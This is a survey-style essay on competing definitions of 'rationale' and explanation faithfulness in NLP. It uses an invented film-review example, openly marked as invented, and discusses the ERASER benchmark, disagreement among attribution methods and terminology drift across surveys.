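In the older technical sense, to rationalize a prediction is to produce a rationale for it, with no implication that the rationale is false. Lei and colleagues used the term this way for rationales made of selected words, and Wiegreffe and colleagues call a model "self-rationalizing" if it produces a label and an explanation together.

In much of the work on large language models, rationalization means inventing a justification after the fact. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* uses "post-hoc rationalization" for reasoning constructed to justify an answer the model had already reached. Tapwal and colleagues define "rationalization bias" as the systematic production of plausible but unfaithful rationales. This is close to the sense in psychology, where people rationalize when they give an acceptable reason for something they did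 for a different reason.

Ehsan and colleagues combine the two. They observe that people don't always have access to their own reasons and may invent plausible ones when pressed, and they aim to produce this kind of explanation. The older sense is also still in use. In 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues defined a language model's "rationalization capability" as its ability to generate justifications for decisions, which they want to use.

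A reader therefore needs to know which sense a writer intends. In the older sense, "The model rationalized 90% of its predictions" means that the model gave reasons for 90% of them, while in the newer sense it means that the model made those reasons up.

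## Do the definitions select the same thing for one prediction?

The definitions have so far come with different examples, from beer reviews to claims about fruit flies. This section applies them all to a single prediction, so that differences in text or task cannot explain any disagreement between them. The example is invented, including the model and all its probabilities.

A film review has three sentences:

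- A: "The plot is gripping."
- B: "The cast is superb."
- C: "The ending drags."

A classifier reads the review, or part of it, and predicts "positive" if the probability of that label is at least 0.50.

| Text the model reads | Probability of "positive" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.90 | positive |
| A and B | 0.97 | positive |
| A and C | 0.60 | positive |
| B and C | 0.70 | positive |
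| A | 0.85 | positive |
| B | 0.80 | positive |
| C | 0.10 | negative |
| no text | 0.40 | negative |

Adding A or B always raises the probability and adding C always lowers it, whatever else is in the input. The gold label is also positive, so the prediction is correct. If the definitions select different things, the cause is therefore neither erratic model behavior nor a wrong prediction.

### Keeping, deleting and editing

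Sentence A alone keeps the prediction positive, and so does sentence B alone. With no text the prediction is negative, so A and B are each a minimal sufficient set. Carter and colleagues' backward search finds both sets at a threshold of 0.50 but only A at 0.82. At 0.90 it returns A and B together as one set, because neither sentence reaches 0.90 alone.

The rationale that minimizes the training objective of Lei and colleagues also depends on the penalties. Suppose that this model is the encoder, the target rating is 1 and the generator can select only whole sentences. As in the beer experiments, the penalty for a switch is twice the penalty for a word. With a penalty of 0.01 per word, the objective is 0.083 for A and 0.101 for A and B together, so the rationale is A. With a penalty of 0.001, the values are 0.029 and 0.011, so the rationale is A and B.

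Deletion gives a different result. Deleting any one sentence leaves the prediction positive, at 0.70 without A, 0.60 without B and 0.97 without C. The smallest deletion that changes the label is A and B together, which leaves only C and gives 0.10. Deleting either of the other pairs doesn't change the label. A and B are minimal as a deletion, since restoring either sentence restores the prediction, but they aren't minimal as a sufficient set.

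Redundancy causes this difference, as it did with the two sentences about antibiotics. Wiegreffe and Marasović discuss a review that contains the word "great" twice, where an annotator highlights only one of the two. They consider the highlight a valid justification, but the model may have used the other "great", which makes the highlight's faithfulness hard to measure. They conclude that a valid highlight doesn't have to be comprehensive, and that researchers require comprehensiveness to make faithfulness measurable. On this view, A is a valid rationale even though deleting it doesn't change the label.

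Suppose that a contrastive edit changes "gripping" to "dull" and lowers the probability to 0.35. This edit makes the prediction negative by replacing one of the review's eleven words, whereas the deletion that changes the label removes eight. Deleting all of A only removes praise for the plot and leaves the prediction positive at 0.70, while the edit replaces that praise with criticism. Changing "superb" to "awful" might also make the prediction negative, but the example gives no probability for it.

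The edit also distinguishes A from B under the stricter definition of sufficiency, which requires the kept text to guarantee the prediction. If the rest of the review can change only by losing sentences, A and B each guarantee a positive prediction. If "gripping" can be replaced with "dull", B no longer guarantees it, even together with C. Any set that guarantees it must include A.

None of these answers includes C, because C counts against the prediction. Someone deciding whether to see the film may still want to know about the ending. DeYoung and colleagues mention earlier work on "classwise" rationales, which show the support for each possible label. Given C alone, the model assigns "negative" a probability of 0.90, so C is strong evidence for that verdict. A rationale containing all the evidence for both verdicts would be the whole review, and even one containing just enough evidence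 for each would need C and either A or B.

### Scoring the candidates

Instead of asking whether the label changes, DeYoung and colleagues measure how far the model's confidence falls. For a rationale R and the label predicted from the full text, they define two scores:

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(only R)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(full text without R)

Here p is the probability of that label. A low sufficiency score is good because it means the rationale alone preserves most of the model's confidence. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model loses confidence without the rationale.

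| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 |
| B | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| C | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.97 = −0.07 |
| A and B | 0.90 − 0.97 = −0.07 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |
| A, B and C | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |

Sentence A is a better rationale than sentence B on sufficiency but a worse one on comprehensiveness, although both scores are meant to measure faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible in general.

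In this review, C causes the reversal. Sufficiency favors A because the prediction's probability is higher with A alone (0.85) than with B alone (0.80). Comprehensiveness favors B because deleting B, which leaves A and C, lowers the probability further (to 0.60) than deleting A, which leaves B and C (to 0.70). If the review consisted only of A and B, deleting one sentence would leave exactly the other, so A would win on both scores.

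C also makes A look more sufficient. Adding B to A raises the probability from 0.85 to 0.97, and adding C then lowers it to 0.90. These effects partly cancel out, so the difference is only 0.05 even though B and C both affect the prediction. This fits the finding of *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) that sufficiency captures how the text outside the rationale affects the prediction. The paper also warns that it is unclear what a high or low score means in absolute terms. Researchers mostly use the scores to rank explanation methods.

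Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, address part of this problem by comparing each score with the model's output on an empty text. In their example, a model classified a harmless Wikipedia comment as "no attack", but it classified an empty text the same way, so an empty rationale looked almost perfectly sufficient. Their correction divides by the difference between the full-text and no-text probabilities, here 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. They also flip sufficiency so that higher is better. A then scores 0.90 on sufficiency and B scores 0.80, while on comprehensiveness A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.60. The two measures still rank A and B in opposite orders, because the correction uses the same divisor for both sentences.

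Redundancy can make the two scores differ much more in real data. In another comment studied by Carton and colleagues, an annotator marked one personal attack and missed a second. The marked attack had a sufficiency of 1.0, the best possible value on their reversed scale, but a comprehensiveness of only 0.001, because the model could still use the second attack when the first was removed.

A and B together do better than either sentence alone on both scores. They also do better than the whole review, because leaving out C raises the model's confidence and leaving only C pushes it below the no-text level. But they are not a minimal sufficient set, since either one alone would be enough. The scores don't penalize length, so they can't show that a sentence is unnecessary. For methods that rank words by importance, DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix the number of words at the average length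 of the human rationales in each dataset. If that length allows only one sentence here, the choice is again between A and B, and each does better on one of the scores.

Whether A and B together beat A alone on sufficiency also depends on counting extra confidence as an improvement. Lei and colleagues defined a rationale as text that leads to nearly the same prediction as the full text. By that definition A alone does better, because its prediction is 0.05 away from the full text's 0.90, while the prediction from A and B together is 0.07 away.

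### An explanation outside the review

A free-text rationale for the same prediction might read, "The reviewer praises the plot and the cast, which outweighs the complaint about the ending." This rationale is true of the review, fits the model's probabilities, and states how the praise and the complaint combine.

Neither score applies to the explanation, because it isn't part of the review. If we compute them anyway, there is nothing to delete, so the probability stays at 0.90 and comprehensiveness is 0. Keeping only the parts of the review in the explanation leaves no text, which gives a probability of 0.40, so sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. A false explanation, such as one praising the film's music, would get the same scores.

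*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) extends both scores to written explanations for tasks that combine images and text. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) replaces sufficiency with a test that builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the prediction stays the same. In one task, the model picked which of two sentences contradicts common sense. The researchers replaced the sensible sentence with the model's explanation, and the prediction changed for between 23% and 40% of explanations, depending on the model. The way the new input is built has to suit the task. For inference between two sentences, it relied on explanations that follow fixed patterns such as "X is the same as Y", and the researchers could not find a way to build one for commonsense questions. For the film review, someone would have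 to decide how to turn the explanation back into a review, and the result would depend partly on that decision.

Atanasova and colleagues also insert words that change the prediction and check whether the new explanation mentions them. In one case, a model had to compare a description of a man in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit." Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the label from neutral to contradiction, but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person," didn't mention "blue." This is good evidence against the explanation of the new prediction, but it doesn't directly test the explanation of the original one.

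In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, the choice of measure also affected which written explanations the researchers selected as examples for a prompt.

### Different questions

For the same review and the same prediction, the definitions give these answers:

| Definition | Answer | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human highlight for the gold label | probably A, B or both | What would convince a reader that the label is right? |
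| Short snippet (Lei and colleagues) | A, or A and B if the length penalty is small | Which short selection leads to the right rating? |
| Minimal sufficient set | A, and separately B | What is enough to keep the prediction? |
| Set that guarantees the prediction, with "dull" permitted | a set that includes A | What must stay fixed so that no permitted change alters the prediction? |
| Smallest label-changing deletion | A and B together | What has to go before the prediction changes? |
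| Contrastive edit | "gripping" becomes "dull" | What small change would have made the prediction negative? |
| Evidence for both verdicts | A, B and C | What counts for and against the prediction? |
| Best single sentence by sufficiency | A | Which sentence alone preserves the most confidence? |
| Best single sentence by comprehensiveness | B | Which sentence would the model lose the most confidence without? |
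| Free-text rationale | praise for plot and cast outweighs the slow ending | How does the evidence lead to the prediction? |

All of these answers are correct, but to different questions. This is why A can be a complete rationale by one definition and only half of one by another. It doesn't explain every difference, since thresholds of 0.50 and 0.90 are looser and stricter versions of the same question. No further measurement of this model would show which definition is right, because the example already gives the model's output for every selection of sentences.

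A reader can mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, a rationale can mean either that the prediction depends on the selected text or that this text is enough to support it. If a system highlights A without specifying which meaning applies, a reader may wrongly conclude that the model would have classified the review as negative without the praise for the plot, even though B and C together still give 0.70. Similarly, a reader who sees only the change from "gripping" to "dull" may conclude that the positive prediction needs a good plot, although praise for the cast alone gives 0.80.

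## What goes wrong when methods with different definitions are compared?

In the film review example, every probability was exact, so only the definitions could cause disagreement. In real comparisons, the measurements are also noisy. Researchers approximate the importance of words, run models on texts with words missing, and score the results against annotators who disagree with each other. Two methods can therefore get different scores even when they share a definition. Better measurement would reduce these differences, but methods with different definitions would still produce different results even if every measurement were exact.

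### The ERASER benchmark

Around 2020, researchers could rarely compare their explanation methods. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) covers 50 papers, 32 of which had no standardized evaluation or only an informal one. DeYoung and colleagues built ERASER because people were using different datasets and metrics with different aims, which made progress hard to track. Its scores are outdated because far stronger models have replaced the ones it tested, but the comparison failed in ways that don't depend on those models.

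ERASER puts seven existing datasets into one format, with a label and human rationales for each text. The lengths below are average token counts, where a token is a word or punctuation mark.

| Dataset | Task | Length of text | Length of one marked passage | Human agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | effect of a treatment in a clinical trial report | 4,761 | 39.3 | not measured |
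| BoolQ | yes/no question about a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 110.2 | 0.618 |
| Movie Reviews | positive or negative | 774 | 7.7 | 0.712 |
| FEVER | claim supported or refuted | 327 | 31.3 | 0.854 |
| MultiRC | reading comprehension | 303 | 21.5 | 0.728 |
| CoS-E | commonsense question | 28 | 7.4 | 0.619 |
| e-SNLI | inference between two sentences | 16 | 1.8 | 0.743 |

A "rationale" is a word or two in e-SNLI, a phrase in the film reviews, a sentence in FEVER and a long passage in BoolQ. The instructions to annotators differed too. In the original film reviews, annotators marked between 7% and 9% of the text. DeYoung and colleagues hired annotators to mark all the evidence, and these annotators marked 19% of the text in a sample of 50 reviews.

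The agreement figures measure two different things. For BoolQ, the film reviews and e-SNLI, the researchers compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own vote. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the team annotated a sample themselves and compared the result with the existing rationales. The FEVER figure also comes from only 24 documents. It would be rash to conclude from these figures that FEVER's rationales are more reliable than BoolQ's.

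### Methods excused from the faithfulness tests

ERASER includes models that select words or sentences and methods that give every word a weight. DeYoung and colleagues counted the selections as faithful by construction, so they scored the selecting models only on their predictions and agreement with human rationales. They scored the weighting methods on sufficiency and comprehensiveness as well.

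Nobody can tell from ERASER whether Lei and colleagues' 2016 method gives more faithful rationales than a weighting method. ERASER also uses different measures of human agreement for the two kinds of method, so readers can compare only the accuracy of their predictions.

The exemption depends on defining faithfulness by what the predicting component reads. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022) still calls such models "inherently faithful" on the same grounds. If the definition also covers the selecting component, a selection can be unfaithful, as the punctuation codes were. Better measurement can't settle which definition to use.

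Applying the missing scores would not be simple either, because sufficiency requires a prediction from the full text, and the predicting component was never trained on full texts. The hotel-review encoder that correctly classified 1% of positive reviews would get a very poor score for a reason unrelated to its rationales.

### Sentences against words

One of ERASER's selection models is a pipeline of two BERT networks. For most datasets, the first network selects sentences and the second predicts the label from them. Lei and colleagues' model can instead select any words. DeYoung and colleagues compare both models' selections with human rationales. They count the tokens that a predicted passage and a human passage share, and divide by the number that appear in at least one of them. A predicted passage counts as a match if the result is above 0.5, and they use the matches to calculate an overlap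 F1 score.

On FEVER, the sentence selector scores 0.835 and the Lei model 0.218, but on the film reviews the Lei model scores higher, with 0.124 against 0.075.

Part of the FEVER gap comes from the Lei model's use of GloVe, an older set of fixed word representations, rather than from the difference between selecting sentences and selecting words. The BERT version needed too much computation for that dataset. MultiRC is a fairer test because its rationales are sentences and both models used BERT. The sentence selector also leads there, by 0.416 to 0.271, so the reversal holds, although the lead is much smaller than on FEVER.

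The choice of unit and the definition of a human rationale can decide whether a system's answer counts as correct. Sentences in the film reviews average 21 tokens, and the phrases the original annotators marked average about 8. A system that returns the right sentence therefore has an overlap of less than 0.4 and gets no credit. With the fuller annotation, marked phrases average about 13 tokens, so the overlap is about 0.6 and the same answer counts as correct.

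Counting individual tokens instead of passages changes the ranking again. On MultiRC, the Lei model then leads 0.456 to 0.412. On the film reviews, training the Lei model on human rationales raised its overlap score from 0.012 to 0.124 but lowered its token score from 0.322 to 0.285. Without that training, it probably picked many of the right words in fragments too scattered to match a phrase.

Other low scores come from failed experiments. On MultiRC and CoS-E, the Lei model without human rationales scores zero on both measures because its training collapsed. These scores are evidence that the training procedure is unstable, not that selecting words is a flawed approach.

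### Attention against LIME

ERASER's weighting methods explain the same trained model, so different predictions can't account for their different scores. Attention ranks words by the weights that the network uses to mix information from them. LIME removes random sets of words, records how the prediction changes and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, in which a word's weight is its importance. The gradient method ranks words by their gradients, which MiCE also used to choose the words to edit. On the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues report:

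| Method | Agreement with human rationales (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Agreement here is the area under a precision-recall curve, which is large when a method gives its highest weights to the words that people marked. Attention ranks first on this measure and LIME last, while comprehensiveness reverses the order. The pattern is too regular to be noise, since LIME beats attention on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets and attention beats LIME on human agreement in five of them. Agreement measures plausibility and comprehensiveness is meant to measure faithfulness, so we should not expect one method to win on both.

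Smaller differences are less trustworthy. On the film reviews, LIME's lead over attention in sufficiency is only 0.004. On FEVER, attention has the same sufficiency score as a random order of words (0.122) and agrees with people slightly less than the random order does.

Comprehensiveness isn't a neutral test of these methods either. LIME finds important words by removing words, and the test also removes words. Lyu and colleagues warn that such tests treat explanation methods that perturb the input as the ground truth. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) search directly for the selection with the best score. Their search beat the next-best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 points on comprehensiveness. This is the right way to find a good rationale if the score defines one,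 but if the score is only a proxy, the search may also exploit its faults.

### One name for several tests

In the simplest version of the ERASER scores, DeYoung and colleagues cut each ranking off at the average length of the human rationales, so the human definition becomes part of a test that is supposed to be about the model. For the film reviews, the cut-off is roughly 70 tokens with the original annotation and would be about twice that with the fuller one. If a classifier bases its prediction on the single word "Iran", a method that ranks "Iran" first has found the whole reason, but the test will still add dozens of irrelevant words to the rationale.

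*A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) also points out that using a different cut-off for each dataset makes scores incomparable across datasets. For the scores in the table above, DeYoung and colleagues had instead averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. These cut-offs don't depend on the length of human highlights, but the choice of percentages is also arbitrary. One percent of a film review is about eight tokens, as long as a typical human highlight, while one percent of an e-SNLI text is less than one token.

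Later papers keep the names of the scores but change the percentages. Hase and colleagues average over 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) uses steps of 10%, from 10% to 100%, and counts only tokens that contribute positively to the prediction. A comprehensiveness score of 0.2 in one of these papers therefore can't be compared with 0.2 in another, even for the same model and text.

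### How much do explanation methods disagree?

Some researchers have compared the methods' outputs directly, without deciding which is best. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested attention and five other methods on five datasets. The models they explained were a BiLSTM, an older network that reads a text word by word in both directions, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For each dataset, they trained three copies of each model and explained 500 predictions per copy. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on whether two methods rank each pair of words in the same order. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

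For DistilBERT, most correlations were below 0.3. On pairs of questions from Quora, LIME had a correlation of 0.003 with DeepLIFT, a method that traces a prediction back through the network. Agreement was often much higher for the BiLSTM, especially on film reviews. On short review sentences, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, had a correlation of 0.87 for the BiLSTM but 0.05 for DistilBERT.

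That drop could still come from the different definitions. If each word simply adds its own contribution to the score, many definitions of importance give the same ranking. They give different rankings when words affect each other's contributions, as the sentences did in the film review, and such interactions may be more common in DistilBERT.

Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP give better evidence of measurement error because they share a definition. SHAP defines a unique contribution for each word, but computing it exactly takes too long, so the two methods approximate it in different ways. Their results should still agree. For DistilBERT, their correlations range from only 0.04 to 0.18, so at least one of them must often be a poor approximation.

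Kendall's tau can also exaggerate disagreement, because it gives the order of unimportant words as much influence as the order of important ones. In one example from Neely and colleagues, nearly all the methods highlight the word "technically" and the highlights look similar, yet the average correlation is 0.01.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, avoid this by comparing only the highest-ranked words. They ran six methods on DistilBERT's predictions for the 9,842 test pairs of e-SNLI. Their agreement score for two methods is 0.5 if the selections have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. The average score was 0.61 for single tokens and 0.69 for short phrases.

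Comparing phrases helps because methods differ systematically in the words they prefer. When plain gradients picked the noun in a two-word phrase such as "the ships", a variant that multiplies the gradient by the input picked "the" about half the time. Three of the six methods also chose punctuation in about a tenth of their selections. A researcher will count "the" and "ships" as a disagreement when asking which word mattered, but as agreement when asking only which phrase mattered.

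The improvement is less impressive when chance overlap is estimated more accurately. Kamp and colleagues compare 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases with random baselines of 0.54 and 0.57, but those baselines assume four selected tokens per text. The methods selected varying numbers of tokens, often more than four, which makes chance overlap more likely. When the researchers later shuffled each method's own scores, the baselines were 0.56 to 0.60 for tokens and 0.64 to 0.69 for phrases. On average, the original 0.61 and 0.69 are only about 0.03 above chance. With a stricter cut-off that ignored negative scores, all six methods beat their baselines.

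Kamp and colleagues cautiously treat agreement between methods as a sign of faithfulness, because a result that holds up under different methods is more likely to be right, though some methods may agree because they have similar designs. Neely and colleagues reject agreement as a test because it assumes a single ideal ranking of words by importance. If two words together create a contradiction, neither has to be more important than the other. Their objection seems right for methods with different definitions, but if two approximations of SHAP disagree, at least one is inaccurate. Neely and colleagues suggest checking explanations against human intuition instead, but this would only test plausibility.

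### Texts unlike any in training

Tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness run the model on texts with words missing. A model trained on fluent sentences may lose confidence because the text is broken, even if the missing words were unimportant. The scores also depend on what replaces the missing words. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (2024) notes that using a padding symbol favours methods that select words far from that symbol in meaning.

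The best-known evidence comes from images. Lyu and colleagues recount that Hooker and colleagues (2019) removed the features ranked most important from both training and test images, then retrained the classifier. Even with 90% of the features gone, it reached decent accuracy. When a classifier is tested without retraining, much of its drop in accuracy may therefore come from how unfamiliar the altered images are. Lyu and colleagues consider the problem more serious for text, because removing one word can make a sentence ungrammatical, while removing one pixel hardly changes a picture.

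Hase and colleagues find this argument incomplete. They say the cause of the fall is clear for a particular trained model, because replacing the words changed the prediction. How the model would have reacted after different training is, in their view, a question about another model. Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to show what a model has learned to treat as evidence.

In one thought experiment, a BERT classifier is trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To measure the importance of "superb", a researcher replaces it with a mask symbol and compares the outputs. The mask never appeared with a label during training, so the classifier's output for it depends largely on the initial weights and training settings. The researcher therefore measures the importance of every word in the dictionary against an arbitrary output.

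So the objection also depends on how a rationale is defined. Carter and colleagues define a sufficient subset by what a model does when everything else is masked, so under their definition strange masked text does not introduce error. But if a rationale has to show what the model learned from its data, the same score is a noisy measure.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- *Retrain without the selected words.* This is Hooker and colleagues' approach. It makes the shortened texts familiar, but the retrained model is no longer the one that needs explaining. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) adds that the test can't tell an unfaithful explanation from redundant data, because a retrained model can learn to use the remaining clues.
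- *Use a separate evaluator trained on masked texts.* *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes this approach as more concerned with justifying the label than with explaining the model.
- *Train the model itself on masked copies.* For each training text, Hase and colleagues add a copy that keeps a random 5% to 50% of the words and the original label. This cost 0.7 points of accuracy on average over six datasets and changed the explanation scores drastically, which suggests that unfamiliar inputs had influenced them. But a hospital with an existing classifier would have to retrain it first. Copies with almost no evidence might also teach a model to memorise fragments, as the encoder trained on random pieces of beer reviews did.
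- *Shift the words' representations slightly instead of deleting words.* Lyu and colleagues point out that a shift of the same size may keep one word close to other real words but move another away from all of them.
- *Plant a known clue.* Researchers assign labels at random, then change every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. A model that predicts the labels must be using the articles, so a method that highlights other words is wrong.

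The last test is the clearest way to detect bad measurement, although Lyu and colleagues caution that success on artificial data may not carry over to real data. The test still requires a definition of a rationale. If a review contains ten copies of "the", a sufficient rationale may need to include only one of them, while a comprehensive rationale may need all ten. In 2024, Lyu and colleagues concluded that NLP still had no perfect fix for the problems with tests based on altered inputs.

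### Do sufficient rationales help a model learn?

If sufficiency measures how informative a rationale is, rationales with good scores should be useful for training. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, a November 2025 study by Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, tested this with human rationales. It used six datasets in 14 versions and four small language models, each trained three times per task. In one experiment, the models learned to identify the words in the rationale. In another, they learned the original task with an extra penalty that pushed their attention towards those words.

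The penalty improved average performance in 6 to 8 of the 14 versions, depending on the model. BERT gained most at recognising arguments on new topics, where its F1 score rose from 0.69 to about 0.79. Across the six datasets, BERT's gains tended to be larger where sufficiency was better (correlation −0.49), but with so few datasets this could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The other models showed weak correlations or none. Sufficiency was also unrelated to how well the models identified rationale words.

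It made little difference whether the other words were deleted or masked. The average scores from the two procedures had the same sign in 13 of 14 versions for BERT and 12 of 14 for Pythia, another of the models. The choice between deletion and masking therefore probably didn't cause the weak results. The objection about unfamiliar texts remains, since both procedures produce them.

The definition of the human rationale had a clearer effect. For a dataset of hateful posts, the researchers combined several annotators' highlights in two ways. Keeping every word that anyone had marked gave better sufficiency for all four models than keeping only the words that everyone had marked. The larger rationales also tended to help more in training. Some of the advantage in sufficiency may come from their length, because a longer selection leaves out less of the text.

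When individual texts were compared, BERT's predictions on the argument-recognition task were correct 62 percentage points more often for the tenth of texts with the worst sufficiency scores than for the tenth with the best. The researchers had expected the opposite, and they base their conclusion that sufficiency reflects the surrounding text mainly on this result.

Much of this result may come from the formula itself. The study computes sufficiency from the probability of the gold label, whereas ERASER uses the predicted label. With two labels, a score above 0.5 is possible only if the model gave the gold label a probability above 0.5 on the full text, and so predicted correctly. A score below −0.5 is possible only if the model predicted incorrectly. The study finds exactly these thresholds in its data. ERASER's formula would not create them, because it starts from the probability of the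 predicted label, whether or not that label is correct.

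## Why has the field not settled on shared terms?

Researchers have known for years that their terms do not match. In *A Survey of Explainable AI Terminology* (2019), Clinciu and Hastie asked for a standard vocabulary. Two years later, Wiegreffe and Marasović still found no consensus on what to call the types of explanation, and in 2024 Kotonya and Toni found no agreed definition of an explanation for an NLP prediction. This may be because separate lines of work adopted the same word, papers changed definitions when they cited them, and surveys sorted explanations by different properties. The idea of an accurate explanation may also leave open choices that no vocabulary can settle.

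### Separate origins

Zaidan and colleagues needed phrases that would help train a classifier, Lei and colleagues needed words from which a network could make its prediction, and Wadden and colleagues needed sentences that would convince an expert. All three groups used the word "rationale", but none could simply have adopted another group's definition. Lei and colleagues' definition would not have suited Wadden and colleagues, for instance, because evidence for a scientific claim should not depend on which network someone later trains.

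Researchers were using "rationale" in two senses for neural models as early as 2016. *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2016) describes a network that scores the sentences of a document and shows the highest-scoring ones as rationales. For example, it showed "The study was performed double blind" for a study it classified as having a low risk of bias. These rationales are the sentences that "most influenced" the classification, whereas those of Lei and colleagues are words that are enough by themselves to make the prediction. Even the most influential sentence may not be enough for that.

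Surveys give different dates for the start of this research. Gurrapu and colleagues say that Zaidan and colleagues introduced rationalization to NLP in 2007. *From outputs to insights* (Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2024), a survey of 88 publications, dates it from Lei and colleagues in 2016 and assigns the earlier papers to a different field, "learning with rationales". A third survey, *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, starts from papers that cite Zaidan and colleagues. It mostly leaves out tasks with several inputs, such as fact verification (which needs a claim and a document), because it is unclear which inputs a rationale should cover.

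Reused annotations have further blurred the meaning of "rationale". Wiegreffe and Marasović note that the marked sentences in MultiRC, one of the ERASER datasets, were originally used to check that each question required several sentences. In another dataset, people rated the sentiment of short phrases from film reviews. Researchers later merged the phrases that matched a review's label and treated the result as a highlight, although nobody had asked the annotators why the review deserved its label.

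These origins explain why "rationale" has several meanings, but not why researchers still disagree. New names could have separated the meanings. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed "highlights" for selected words, and Wiegreffe and Marasović adopted it. Fact-checking researchers often say "evidence". Even within work on selected snippets, Lei, Yu and DeYoung, each writing with colleagues, differ on whether a rationale must be comprehensive.

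### What changes when papers cite a definition

SciFact takes the word "rationale" from Lei and colleagues but defines it by an expert's judgement, which was reasonable for a new task. Other papers change Lei and colleagues' definition while reporting it. Their 2016 paper defines a rationale as a short, coherent selection from the text that leads to nearly the same prediction as the full text. According to Kotonya and Toni, Lei and colleagues consider rationales to be the parts of the input "that are the most relevant for the predictions". Jourdan's doctoral thesis, *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), credits them with looking for minimal text segments. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), which also cites them, describes a rationale as the part of the input responsible for the prediction.

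These phrases can select different text. In the invented film review, sentence A, which praises the plot, is the best single sentence under the 2016 condition. If "most relevant" means the sentence whose removal lowers confidence the most, the answer is B, which praises the cast. A and B are each minimal, and together they are arguably responsible for the prediction. "Minimal" is also a stronger requirement than Lei and colleagues set, since their training could favour keeping an unneeded word.

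Mendez Guzman and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for three different descriptions of a rationale: a natural-language explanation, a subset of the input that supports the prediction, and the parts on which the prediction relies most. They cite two other papers for the condition the 2016 paper actually sets, which is that a few words should lead to nearly the same output. The names of the networks have also changed. In the 2016 paper, the generator selects the words and the encoder predicts the label, whereas in their survey the encoder selects the words and a decoder predicts the label.

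Papers also credit the criteria for a rationale to different researchers. Wiegreffe and Marasović credit Lei and colleagues with compactness and sufficiency, and Yu and colleagues with adding comprehensiveness. The 2025 paper on input masks credits Yu and colleagues with compactness and sufficiency too. It also describes a sufficient rationale as one that is enough to classify the text *correctly*, which makes the gold label the standard instead of the model's own prediction.

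Small changes in wording can settle questions that the original definition left open. ERASER's definition does not specify whose outputs the snippets support, but Kotonya and Toni's summary specifies a model's outputs. They also describe SciFact's rationales as sentences that together imply the veracity of a claim, omitting the expert who has to judge this and the abstract that the expert has read.

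Most of these changes occur in brief summaries of earlier work, where imprecision need not affect a paper's own method. They probably hide disagreement more often than they cause it. A reader who sees two papers cite Lei and colleagues for "rationale" will naturally assume that the word means the same thing in both. More careful citation would correct that impression, but researchers would still need different objects for different tasks.

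### Four surveys and one highlighted word

Surveys have not settled whether interpretability and explainability differ. Clinciu and Hastie compared dictionary definitions and quotations for four terms: transparency, intelligibility, interpretability and explainability. They arranged the terms in a Venn diagram, in which explanation and interpretation are overlapping ways to make a system intelligible. They concluded that interpreting a model and explaining its behaviour are fundamentally different, and warned against using the terms interchangeably. Their own evidence is less clear, since one dictionary they quote defines "interpret" as "to explain the meaning of something", and one researcher they quote equates interpretability with explainability. Five years later, Lyu and colleagues acknowledged that some earlier work had distinguished the two words, but they used the two interchangeably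 themselves.

The later surveys classify explanations, each by a different property. Suppose a classifier reads the film review and its developers highlight "gripping", because that word has the highest attention weight. The surveys would place this highlight as follows:

| Survey | What it sorts | Where the highlighted word belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Clinciu and Hastie | terms for understandable systems | probably interpretability, where they list visualisation |
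| Wiegreffe and Marasović | the form of an explanation | highlight, as opposed to free-text or structured |
| Mendez Guzman and colleagues | whether the explanation must come from the input | extractive, in the attention-based group |
| Lyu and colleagues | how a method obtains the explanation | analysis of model-internal structures |

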